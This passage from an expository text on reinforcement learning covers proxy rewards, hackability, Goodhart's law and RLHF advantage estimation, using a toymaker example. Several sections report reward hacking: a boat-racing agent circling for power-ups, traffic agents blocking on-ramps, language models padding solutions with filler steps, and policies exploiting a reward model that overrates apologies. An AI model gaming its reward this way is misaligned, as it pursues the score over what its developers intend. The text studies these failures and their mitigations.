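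Conversely, Ng and colleagues proved that if nothing is known about the transitions and rewards, any other kind of addition could make the best policy worse than another in some MDP. (Under discounting, adding a constant $k$ is a form of shaping, with a potential of $-k/(1-\gamma)$ in every state.) If the transitions are known, a designer has more freedom and can, for example, move reward from one possible next state to another as long as the average $r(s,a)$ stays the same. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) characterises all the changes that preserve the optimal policies.

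A change to the rewards can leave the best policy the same but reorder the others. Suppose the original toymaker pays a fine of 1 for each period in which the toy is unsuccessful and he does no research. Under policy B he never pays the fine, and B remains the best policy. But the gain from advertising alone falls from 1.67 to 1.33, below the 1.42 from research alone. A toymaker who could afford only one of the two would now choose research, even though advertising has the higher gain under the original rewards.

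### A bonus worth going round in circles for

Shaping can favor a worse policy when the learner can collect a bonus repeatedly without an offsetting penalty. Suppose the original toymaker receives a bonus of 5 each time a failure turns into a success. This happens in about 16% of periods under Policy B and about 29% with research alone, because a toymaker who doesn't advertise fails more often. Including the bonus, research alone earns 2.88 per period and Policy B earns 2.78. The toymaker therefore stops advertising, and the gain without the bonus falls from 2 to 1.42.

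Subtracting 5 whenever a success turns into a failure removes the problem. After turning a failure into a success, the toymaker must fall back into failure before earning the bonus again, so the bonuses and penalties almost cancel over time. Together, the bonus and penalty form a potential difference with $\gamma = 1$. Ng and colleagues trace several well-known shaping "bugs" to rewards that lack this form. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) cite a boat-racing program that went in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track.

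### A proxy that loses money

Suppose the cost of advertising rises by 2, so that a successful toy with advertising earns 2 instead of 4. Suppose also that the toymaker hires a manager and judges them by the share of periods with a successful toy. This share is a proxy reward, which the manager optimises instead of the profit the toymaker cares about.

| Policy | Share of periods with a success (proxy) | Average profit |
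|---|---|---|
| A: no spending | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 | 1 |
| Research only | 7/12 ≈ 0.58 | 17/12 ≈ 1.42 |
| Advertising only | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 | 1/3 ≈ 0.33 |
| B: both | 7/9 ≈ 0.78 | 4/9 ≈ 0.44 |

The manager chooses Policy B, which earns less than half as much as doing nothing. The proxy has some basis, since a success always earns more than a failure, but it leaves out what successes cost. If the manager introduced research first, the share of successes and the profit would rise together, which would seem to confirm that the proxy works. Only the second step, advertising, raises the share of successes while lowering the profit.

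### When can a proxy never mislead?

Skalse and colleagues call two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. If a proxy reward and the true reward are unhackable, no change in policy that increases the proxy reward can lower the true reward, however that change was found.

Some incomplete proxies pass this test when there are few policies to compare. In one of their examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, and each clean room is worth 1. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning just the attic, worth 1, above cleaning the bedroom and kitchen, worth 2.

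Two reward functions are unhackable if no change of policy raises the value under one while lowering it under the other. This condition is very restrictive when it must hold over all stationary policies, including randomised ones. If there are finitely many states and actions, at least two actions, every state is reachable, and rewards depend only on the present state and action, then two unhackable reward functions either rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This holds for any such process, regardless of its transition probabilities and discount factor.

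The reason is that expected reward is a weighted sum of a policy's occupancy shares. Each reward function therefore has a single direction, among the changes in these shares that policies can bring about, in which it rises fastest. Let $a$ and $b$ be the directions for the true reward and the proxy, both of length 1. If they differ, a small step in the direction $a - b$ changes the two rewards in proportion to

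$$a\cdot(a-b) = 1 - a\cdot b > 0 \qquad \text{and} \qquad b\cdot(a-b) = a\cdot b - 1 < 0.$$

The step raises the true reward and lowers the proxy, and the opposite step does the reverse. If a policy gives every action some probability, both steps from it lead to other policies. The argument needs only a small region of policies, so the result still holds among nearly optimal policies and among nearly deterministic ones, as Skalse and colleagues show.

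In the toymaker example, a proxy reward can be unhackable over the deterministic policies but hackable once randomised policies are included. Suppose the proxy gives 0.5 for each period with research and −1 for each period with advertising. Research alone scores 0.21, Policy A scores 0, and the two policies with advertising tie at −0.67. The proxy never reverses the order of these four deterministic policies by profit, so it is unhackable over them. But a toymaker who advertises in 95% of successful periods and does no research scores higher than Policy B on the proxy (−0.62 against −0.67) and earns less profit (0.38 against 0.44).

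Skalse and colleagues also stated that every finite set of policies with at least two different occupancies has an unhackable proxy of this kind. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds the missing condition that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line. With only two policies, for instance, a proxy that distinguishes them either agrees with the true reward or reverses it. The same paper studies errors in the transition probabilities instead of the rewards. It finds that, apart from trivial cases, two different models will also rank some pair of policies in opposite orders if the set of policies is large enough. For finite sets, the conditions that guarantee an unhackable proxy don't guarantee a safe alternative model.

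Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task will always be hackable if we treat it as a proxy for everything people value. That follows from the theorem, but the definition of hackability is very strict. It counts a pair of policies even if no learner would ever move from one to the other, and even if the difference in true reward is tiny. Whether optimisation does harm depends on which policies the learner moves through, and Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking.

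### Why the true reward rises and then falls

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) study that path in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

They treat policies as points in the polytope of occupancy measures, as in the dual linear program. For the toymaker this polytope is a quadrilateral. Let $x$ be the share of periods with advertising and $y$ the share with research. Balancing the moves into and out of the success state gives

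$$\text{share of successes} = \tfrac49 + \tfrac13(x+y), \qquad \text{average profit} = 1 - x + y.$$

The corners $(x,y)$ are (0, 0) for Policy A, (0, 5/12) for research alone, (2/3, 0) for advertising alone and (7/9, 2/9) for Policy B. Both activities raise the proxy, but only research raises the profit.

To see a rise followed by a fall, suppose advertising costs only 1 more than it originally did, so the average profit is $1 + y$. Suppose the manager starts at Policy A and always changes the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, with distances measured over all four state-action shares. The share of advertising then grows twice as fast as the share of research until the path reaches an edge.

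| Point on the path | Share of successes | Profit, advertising costs 1 more | Profit, advertising costs 2 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 0.44 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The edge | 0.72 | 1.28 | 0.72 |
| Policy B | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.44 |

At the edge, the toymaker does research after every failure and advertises after 77% of successes. The only way to raise the proxy further is to advertise more, which leads to fewer failures and so less research. The path then follows the edge, and profit starts to fall.

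The same thing can happen in larger problems. If the angle between the true reward and the proxy is below 90 degrees, both rise along the first stretch of the path, through the interior. Each time the path reaches a new boundary, it must turn further from the proxy's direction, and after one of these turns the true reward may start to fall. In the toymaker's case, the angle is about 58 degrees when advertising costs 1 more. It is about 107 degrees when advertising costs 2 more, so the profit falls from the start.

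The picture also gives a stopping rule. Suppose we know that the true reward lies within an angle $\theta$ of the proxy, with $\theta$ below 90 degrees. If the path makes an angle $\varphi$ with the proxy, some true reward that fits this knowledge falls along the path exactly when $\varphi + \theta$ exceeds 90 degrees. So we stop there, which in terms of measurable quantities means when

$$\frac{\text{increase in the proxy}}{\text{distance moved}} < \sin\theta \times \text{the steepest possible rate of increase}.$$

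With $\theta = 58$ degrees, the manager stops at the edge and earns 1.28, which is more than Policy B earns but less than the 1.42 that research alone would earn.

Karwowski and colleagues tested these ideas on grid worlds, random MDPs and tree-shaped problems, using proxies that mixed the true reward with another random reward. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases. This figure counts any fall, however small, and would change with a different way of choosing rewards. The stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the problem, because it has to protect against every true reward within the assumed angle, including many that would have kept rising. It offers no protection if the real angle is larger than the assumed one.

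### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

People usually choose a proxy because it has correlated with what they care about. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this. A proxy must have a positive correlation $r$ with the true reward over the states and actions of some base policy, such as current practice. Reward hacking occurs if optimising the proxy gives a lower true reward than the base policy. The base policy's true reward thus serves as a threshold, which Skalse's definition lacks, and a proxy isn't counted as hackable merely for being imperfect. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the same definition and proves that its repaired proxies are not hackable under it.

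A high correlation doesn't prevent hacking. If the base policy is a coin toss for every expense, and advertising again costs 2 more, the correlation between profit and the manager's proxy is 0.92, yet Policy B earns 0.44 against 0.89 for the coin toss. With Policy A as the base, the correlation is 1, because a toymaker who never spends sees only two rewards, 6 after a success and −3 after a failure. The correlation is high mainly because successes are profitable, but the toymaker can't choose to succeed. The angle of 107 degrees compares the two rewards only on what a change of policy can achieve.

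Laidlaw and colleagues limit the damage by keeping the new policy's occupancy close to the old one. Write $d_b$ and $d_\pi$ for the occupancies of the base policy and the new policy over states and actions, and let $\chi^2 = \sum d_\pi^2/d_b - 1$. Measure the improvement over the base policy in standard deviations of each reward under the base policy. Then

$$\text{true improvement} \;\ge\; \frac1r\Big(\text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\Big).$$

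The bound needs the same coverage as off-policy evaluation, so Policy A can't be the base for judging Policy B. With the coin toss as the base, B loses at most 0.455 per period under the bound, which is close to its actual loss of 0.444. However, the bound doesn't guarantee that any policy improves on the coin toss unless the correlation exceeds about 0.946.

In the experiments, a penalty based on $\chi^2$ was subtracted from the proxy reward. The table gives the median true reward, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

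| Environment | Base policy | Proxy, no penalty | Penalty on action probabilities | Penalty on occupancy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Tomato watering | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

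In the traffic simulator, the proxy reward was average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the on-ramps, which sped up the motorway but left other drivers waiting indefinitely. Penalising changes in occupancy worked better than penalising changes in action probabilities, most clearly for glucose control. Giving slightly less insulin each time is a small change in action probabilities, but over many steps it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range.

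These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a designer who can't measure the true reward has no way of finding. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, make this criticism and choose the policy differently. They consider every reward function that has correlation $r$ with the proxy and maximise the result under the worst of them. In the same units as before, the worst case is

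$$r \times \text{proxy improvement} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - (\text{proxy improvement})^2}.$$

For the toymaker's Policy B, this lowers the largest possible loss from 0.455 to 0.446. The policies that Liu and colleagues trained had better worst-case rewards than those of Laidlaw and colleagues, and their true rewards were competitive. But the method needs a value for $r$, and Liu and colleagues say there is no principled way to choose one. If a policy does things the reference policy never did, its worst-case reward has no lower limit. Liu and colleagues leave the runs where this happened out of their worst-case figures and report separately how much time the policies spent doing such things, so the figures alone would make a policy look safer than it is.

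Correlation can also fail at the extremes. Suppose the toymaker ranks thousands of business plans by forecast profit, and one forecast in a thousand is far too high because of an error. The top tenth by forecast are mostly good plans, but the top thousandth are mostly errors, with only average true profits. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes how the outcome depends on the tail of the error, meaning how common very large errors are compared with very large true values. As the tail gets heavier, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) adds a milder case in which the correlation disappears but the true reward keeps rising, so a vanishing correlation is a warning sign but doesn't prove harm.

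In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study how much harm a very capable AI system can do by optimising a fixed proxy based on outcomes. They assume that skilfully maximising an unrelated reward would be far worse than acting without any knowledge, since a clumsy system can't change much of the world. Under their conditions, avoiding catastrophe requires either a proxy that carries an impractically large amount of information about the true reward, or a limit on the system's capability. They prove that the right limit also produces valuable results.

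The theorem's practical relevance depends on whether its assumption describes the real world. The assumption doesn't describe the toymaker, whose average profit lies between 1/3 and 17/12 under every policy, so no proxy could do much damage. It is more plausible for a system with many options that nobody has thought of, but the theorem gives no way to tell when a system has enough of them for the assumption to hold.

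### Can a reward express every goal?

So far we have assumed that a true reward exists, even if nobody could write it down. Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis holds that anything we mean by a goal can be treated as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that whether the hypothesis is true depends on what we mean by a goal.

A Markov reward depends only on the latest state, action and next state. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) identifies three kinds of goal that include some no Markov reward can express: a set of acceptable policies, a ranking of policies, and a ranking of finite runs. One example of an inexpressible goal is that a robot on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

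The toymaker has the same difficulty when the budget must fund exactly one activity. The acceptable policies are then advertising alone and research alone, which are opposite corners of the quadrilateral. The unacceptable policies, A and B, are the other two corners. The diagonals cross, so some mixture of the acceptable policies has the same occupancy as some mixture of A and B, and therefore the same expected reward. If each acceptable policy earned more than both A and B, the first mixture would have to earn more than the second, which is a contradiction. So every reward function makes A or B at least as good as one of the acceptable policies.

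Abel and colleagues also give an efficient test, based on linear programming, that finds a suitable reward function if one exists. They drew random sets of acceptable policies for small environments, and in nearly all the settings they tried, some of the sets could not be expressed by any reward function. This happened more often when the acceptable policies differed a lot from one another. The test requires a known environment. A goal may have a suitable reward function in each of two environments but none that works in both.

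Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, start from preferences between probability distributions over histories, not from policies. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may depend on the transition, represents such preferences exactly when five conditions hold:

1. Any two distributions are comparable, though they may be equally good.
2. Preferences don't go round in circles.
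3. Mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, doesn't reverse the preference between them.
4. If one option lies between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.
5. Putting the same transition in front of two futures multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor between 0 and 1, which depends only on that transition.

The first four are John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's conditions for expected utility, and the fifth is new. A version of the proof is written in the proof-checking language Lean.

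The budget example violates the fifth condition. The toymaker prefers futures without research after paying for advertising, but prefers futures with research after saving that money. A factor between 0 and 1 can weaken a preference but can't reverse it. The usual remedy is to add information to the state, in this case a record of which activity the toymaker has already funded. In another counterexample from Abel and colleagues, the goal is to take a particular action in a state that the process never reaches. Bowling and colleagues exclude such goals from the outset, because two policies that always produce the same histories must be equally good.

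Enlarging the state doesn't work for every goal. Suppose the toymaker's expected spending must not exceed 1. A plan that certainly spends 2 is unacceptable, so the toymaker prefers a less profitable plan that spends nothing. Suppose a coin toss then decides between each of these plans and a third that also spends nothing. Both mixtures are acceptable, and the one with the expensive plan earns more, so the toymaker's preference reverses. This violates the third condition.

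Bowling and colleagues attribute the problem with variance penalties to the fifth condition and suggest adding information to the state. But these penalties can also violate the third condition. A toymaker who subtracts three times the variance from the mean prefers a certain 1 to a certain 0, but a certain 0 to an even chance of 0 or 1. Adding a record of past rewards to the state does not remove this violation.

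One reply is that the hypothesis need not cover goals that break the conditions, because such goals are irrational. This is convincing for circular preferences but much less so for a spending limit. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) objects that accepting the hypothesis means giving up goals whose parts are incomparable or incommensurable. For example, someone may have no settled preference between justice and mercy, or may believe that no amount of profit makes up for an injury.

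*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) looks at the practical consequences for tasks with several objectives, tasks that involve risk, and what it calls modal tasks. A modal task concerns what could happen as well as what does happen. One example is always keeping it possible to sell the business. A designer who knows the transition probabilities can work out which states leave that option open and reward the toymaker for staying in them. The same reward could be wrong for another business with the same states and actions but different transition probabilities.

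## How are values computed when a language model is trained on a learned reward?

In most of the problems so far, the rewards were given and the transition probabilities were hard to find. When training a language model, the transitions are trivial, but nobody can write down a reward function for a helpful answer. Developers therefore train a neural network to score answers, then look for a policy with a high expected score.

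### Text as a decision process

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. *From r to Q* (2024) sets this out as a token-level MDP. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, and the action is the next token. The transition just appends that token. The policy is the model, which gives every possible next token a probability. The reward is usually zero until the answer ends, and there is usually no discounting.

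The state contains the whole text, so the Markov property holds, but the number of states is enormous. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 6 × 10¹⁸ four-token texts. The process also never returns to an earlier state. A table of values would be useless because training almost never reaches the same long text twice.

Deterministic transitions make advantages simple. The action value of any token before the last is the value of the text with that token added, so its advantage is

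$$\mathrm{Adv}(s_t,a_t) = V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

If a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem, and a 70% chance after writing one more sentence, that sentence has an advantage of 0.3.

We can also treat the whole answer as one action, which makes the task a bandit problem, a decision with no later states. A policy has the same expected score whether the actions are tokens or whole answers, because the probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The two approaches assign credit differently. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a bandit-style program computes one advantage per answer and gives it to every token, while a token-level program can compute a separate advantage for each token.

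When a tool or a user replies, the transitions become random, and the state grows by a block of text that the policy didn't choose. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses a turn-level MDP for such tasks. The state is the full history up to the latest reply, and the action is the model's entire response to it.

### Scores, values and step scores

Three kinds of network produce numbers during training, and it is easy to mix them up. A learned reward model scores a finished answer. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula

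$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

Only differences between scores appear in the formula, so a score means nothing without another answer to the same prompt to compare it with.

A value network takes an unfinished answer and predicts the average score the current policy would get by completing it. Its target changes whenever the policy does, while the learned reward model normally stays fixed. A process reward model scores the individual steps of an answer, such as the lines of a mathematical solution.

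A model called a reward model sometimes estimates values as well. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, describe an "outcome-supervised reward model", trained to predict whether a solution will turn out to be correct. It estimates the reward when given a finished solution, and when given an unfinished one, it estimates the value under the policy that wrote the training solutions.

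### Why step scores shouldn't be added up

A process reward model can learn from people who mark each step as right or wrong. It can also learn from a program that completes the solution many times from each step and records how often the result is correct. That success rate is the step's action value under the policy that generated the completions. Subtracting the success rate from just before the step gives the step's advantage.

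Suppose a solution starts with a 40% chance of success, and its three steps raise this to 70%, leave it at 70%, and raise it to 90%. The values after each step add up to 2.3, and the advantages, which are the changes in value, add up to 0.5. Ten filler steps that leave the chance at 90% would add 9 to the sum of the values and nothing to the sum of the advantages. Each value already covers the whole future, so adding up values counts the same eventual success at every step.

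Gao and colleagues used PPO to train a model with 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems. The reward was the correctness of the answer plus the sum of the step scores. The model's solutions filled up with short, pointless steps, some just a single word or an emoji, and one such solution had a return of 146.42. The model was less accurate than one trained on correctness alone.

They propose two fixes, both of which made training more stable. "Clip" subtracts a threshold from each score and replaces any positive result with zero, so an extra step can reduce the total reward but never increase it. This may favour solutions with few steps. "Delta" uses the differences between neighbouring scores, so the intermediate scores cancel in the sum, as they do in potential-based shaping.

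Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, also argue for advantages, but not the policy's own. The policy gradient already weights each step by its advantage, so adding the same advantages again only makes the gradient longer. They use the advantages of a second policy, which they call the prover. One simple prover writes $K$ solutions and keeps a correct one if there is any, so it succeeds with probability $1-(1-p)^K$ where the original policy succeeds with probability $p$. Here is how a step that raises $p$ from 10% to 20% looks to different provers:

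| Prover | Success before the step | Success after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy itself | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Best of 4 | 0.34 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Best of 32 | 0.966 | 0.999 | 0.03 |

A very strong prover succeeds from almost anywhere, so its success rate is nearly the same after a good step as after a useless one. When Setlur and colleagues used a strong prover's values as step rewards, the trained models only rephrased the question. With advantages from a suitable prover, models with 2 and 9 billion parameters reached test accuracy over 7% higher than with outcome rewards alone.

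Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, keep the step scores but replace the sum with the minimum, so a solution is worth as much as its worst step. They trained a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model on about 8,000 problems. With summed scores, training collapsed at update 25, and by update 80 the average over five benchmarks had fallen to around 30, from 39.5 before training. The best checkpoints of the other versions scored as follows:

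| Reward | Average of five benchmarks | AMC23 alone | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum step score | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.4 |
| Checked final answers | 48.3 | 60.0 | 45.3 |
| Minimum step score, plus checked answers on a tenth of the problems | 53.3 | 82.5 | 46.0 |

Cheng and colleagues report an average of 49.3 for step scores alone, but their five scores average 48.3. The mixture's lead comes almost entirely from AMC23, a short set of competition problems. The mixture also had the highest average on two other base models, by about 2 to 3 points, so mixing probably helps, but by less than the 53.3 suggests.

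*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) takes its scores for individual proof steps from a proof checker, which can locate the first error exactly, and reports consistent gains over outcome rewards on two sets of theorems. Good step scores remain hard to get outside such settings. *Toward Honest Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (2025) tried scores from language-model judges, matching rules and measures of uncertainty, and found that none helped at any of three model sizes.

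### A reward that depends on the policy

Developers usually also penalise the policy $\pi$ for drifting away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, which is normally the model they started from. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$, the policy then maximises the average of

$$R(x,y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)},$$

where $R$ is the learned score and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence from before, and it splits into one term per token.

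Suppose an answer has a learned score of 1, the reference model gives it a probability of 1%, and $\beta = 0.1$. A policy that gives it a probability of 10% earns 1 − 0.1 × ln 10 = 0.77 for it. If training raises the probability to 50%, the same answer earns only 0.61. So the reward is no longer a fixed function of state and action. In an ordinary MDP some deterministic policy is always among the best, but here the best policy is randomised:

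$$\pi^*(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{R(x,y)/\beta}.$$

An error in the learned score therefore multiplies the odds of one answer against another by $e^{\text{error}/\beta}$, as *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) points out. If $\beta = 0.1$ and an answer's score is 0.2 too high, its odds against the other answers are 7.4 times what they should be.

The reward changes with the policy, which adds a term to the gradient, but that term averages to zero because $\sum_y \pi(y|x)\,\nabla\log\pi(y|x)$ is the gradient of a sum that always equals 1. A program can therefore treat the penalty as a constant and subtract it from the score. If the programmer instead differentiates the log-ratio as part of the training loss, only the term that averages to zero remains. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that this version applies no penalty on average.

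The method GRPO, described below, uses a different formula in the loss, $\rho - \log\rho - 1$ with $\rho = \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi$. It is never negative and its average equals the intended KL divergence, but *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) shows that its gradient is biased. Differentiating the formula gives the gradient of the KL divergence in the opposite direction, from the reference model to the policy. The difference matters for text that the reference model would almost never write. If a policy moves half its probability to such text, the divergence in the opposite direction is only about 0.69, while the intended divergence keeps growing as the text becomes less probable under the reference model.

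### Three ways to estimate an advantage

PPO uses a value network and generalised advantage estimation, which Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015), in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, introduced in this form. The program runs the value network on every unfinished version of the answer, computes the TD errors $\delta_t$, and adds them up from the end backwards:

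$$\hat A_t = \delta_t + \gamma\lambda\,\hat A_{t+1}.$$

The estimate is the same weighted sum of TD errors as in TD($\lambda$), with the same trade-off between noise and bias. With $\lambda = 1$ and no discounting, it is the final score minus the network's prediction, and with $\lambda = 0$ it is a single TD error.

GRPO, from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), drops the value network. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt, and every token of answer $i$ gets the advantage

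$$\hat A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{average score of the group}}{\text{standard deviation of the group}}.$$

*VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) estimates values by Monte Carlo instead. This needs no special simulator for text, because the model can continue any unfinished answer. VinePPO samples $K$ continuations from the start of each step, averages their scores to get $\hat V$, and uses $\hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$ as the step's advantage.

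Suppose a model writes four answers to a mathematics problem and only the first is right. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. GRPO gives every token of the first answer an advantage of 1.73 and every token of the other three an advantage of −0.58.

The second answer has three steps. The first is a good idea that raises the chance of success from 25% to 75%. The second contains an arithmetic slip that lowers the chance to zero, and the third states the wrong result. Suppose PPO's value network predicts 0.3, 0.4 and 0.4 before the three steps, and that VinePPO samples nine continuations from each of those points, of which 2, 7 and 0 succeed.

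| Step | True advantage | GRPO | PPO, $\lambda=1$ | PPO, $\lambda=0$ | VinePPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good idea | 0.50 | −0.58 | −0.30 | 0.10 | 0.56 |
| Slip | −0.75 | −0.58 | −0.40 | 0.00 | −0.78 |
| Wrong result | 0.00 | −0.58 | −0.40 | −0.40 | 0.00 |

GRPO makes the good idea less likely here. Training on many groups corrects this, because the idea appears more often in right answers than in wrong ones, but that takes more data. VinePPO identifies both the good idea and the slip, though its estimate for the first step has a standard error of about 0.2 and the model has to generate extra text at every step.

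Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the objective. If a policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the division weights that problem's gradient by $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, at least for large groups. Training then maximises the sum of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ over problems, which can rank policies differently from average accuracy. For example, solving one problem 99% of the time and another 50% of the time scores higher than solving both 75% of the time, although the average accuracy is lower.

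### Does better credit assignment help?

Kazemnejad and colleagues compared the predictions of PPO's value network with the scores of 256 continuations from each step. The predictions explained 70% to 90% of the variance in scores. But when the researchers sampled five possible next steps and used the network to pick the best one, it did little better than chance for most of the training. One likely reason is that most of the variance comes from some problems being harder than others, so a network can predict scores well without being able to compare steps.

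VinePPO changed only how PPO estimates advantages and kept its other settings. It reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time with a 1.1-billion-parameter model and in two thirds of the time with a 7-billion-parameter model, although each update took longer. It also beat GRPO on both problem sets tested.

Replacing the value network with group averages makes less difference. *AgentArk* (2026) trained models with PPO and with GRPO on the same fixed process reward model, and their accuracies differed by less than 0.7 points in every comparison. Cheng and colleagues found similar curves for GRPO and PPO's estimator over the first 150 updates, and the value network added about 30% to the time for each pass through the networks. If value networks are as poor at comparing steps as Kazemnejad and colleagues found, they give PPO little advantage over GRPO.

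The gap is wider when the model acts over several turns. Li and colleagues compared methods on WebShop, a simulated online shop, and Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The table gives average rewards.

| Task | Model | GRPO | PPO by token | PPO by turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Qwen2.5-3B | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, no reasoning | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| WebShop | Qwen3-1.7B, with reasoning | crashed | 0.54 | 0.55 |
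| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-3B | crashed | 1.93 | 2.29 |
| Sokoban | Qwen2.5-7B | crashed | 2.90 | 3.74 |

When GRPO training didn't crash, the methods performed nearly equally well, so the main benefit of a value network here was stability. Li and colleagues attribute the crashes to noisy estimates and to giving every turn the same advantage. Computing values per turn rather than per token also makes discounting practical, because a factor of 0.95 leaves about 60% of a reward after ten turns but almost none after a thousand tokens. However, these results come from only two tasks, and agents can't always use VinePPO's method, because a live website, for example, can't be reset to an earlier state.

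*What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026) reports tests of models before and after GRPO training on tasks such as multi-turn coding and FrozenLake, a grid game. The trained models completed more tasks when they had plenty of turns, but their lead shrank or reversed when turns were scarce. To compare single decisions, Zhu and colleagues put both versions in the same states and scored their next actions, using exact optimal action values for FrozenLake and unit tests for code.

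| | FrozenLake | Multi-turn coding |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model's action was better | 42.8% | 46.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 65.7% | 67.3% |
| Success after an error, untrained model | 38.6% | 22.9% |
| Success after an error, trained model | 51.3% | 38.5% |

During training on the coding task, the reward for whole runs rose by 0.331 while the average score per step fell by 0.097. These changes can happen together because training rewards an action for where it leads under the policy's own later behaviour, and a policy that recovers well from errors loses less reward when it makes them. The best action also depends on the number of turns left, as it did for the toymaker with a fixed horizon, so a policy trained with one turn limit may not suit another.

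Zhu and colleagues' remedy was to vary the turn limit during training, which improved results across limits. Using exact action values as step rewards also helped on FrozenLake when few turns were available. On a tool-use benchmark without such exact values, GRPO, PPO and a method with finer-grained credit performed about equally.

### How the policy outruns the learned reward

A learned reward model can be accurate on the answers people compared and still be badly wrong on the answers the new policy writes. Imagine a reference model that gives three kinds of answer:

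- good ones, 10% of the time, with a true quality of 1 and a learned score of 1;
- ordinary ones, 89.9% of the time, with 0.5 for both;
- answers padded with apologies, 0.1% of the time, with a true quality of 0 and a learned score of 2.

The apologies are a real case. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a learned reward model that gave high scores to answers containing them. Over the reference model's answers, the average learned score is too high by only 0.002, and a sample of a thousand answers would contain about one bad case. The formula for the best penalised policy gives:

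| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Share of padded answers | Average learned score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| reference model | 0.1% | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 0.4% | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 1.7% | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 9.4% | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| 0.2 | 46% | 1.35 | 0.42 |
| 0.1 | 99.5% | 2.00 | 0.00 |

The learned reward model is the same in every row. Only the policy changes, which changes the share of answers that the model scores incorrectly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares this to off-policy evaluation, where data from one policy may be of little use for evaluating another.

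Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the same rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of people, trained smaller reward models on its outputs, and optimised policies against the smaller models. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) recounts how the smaller model's score kept rising as the policy moved away from its starting point, while the gold score rose and then fell.

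The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports the pattern for methods that learn directly from preferences and for picking the highest-scoring of many answers. The pattern can appear before training has completed one pass through the data.

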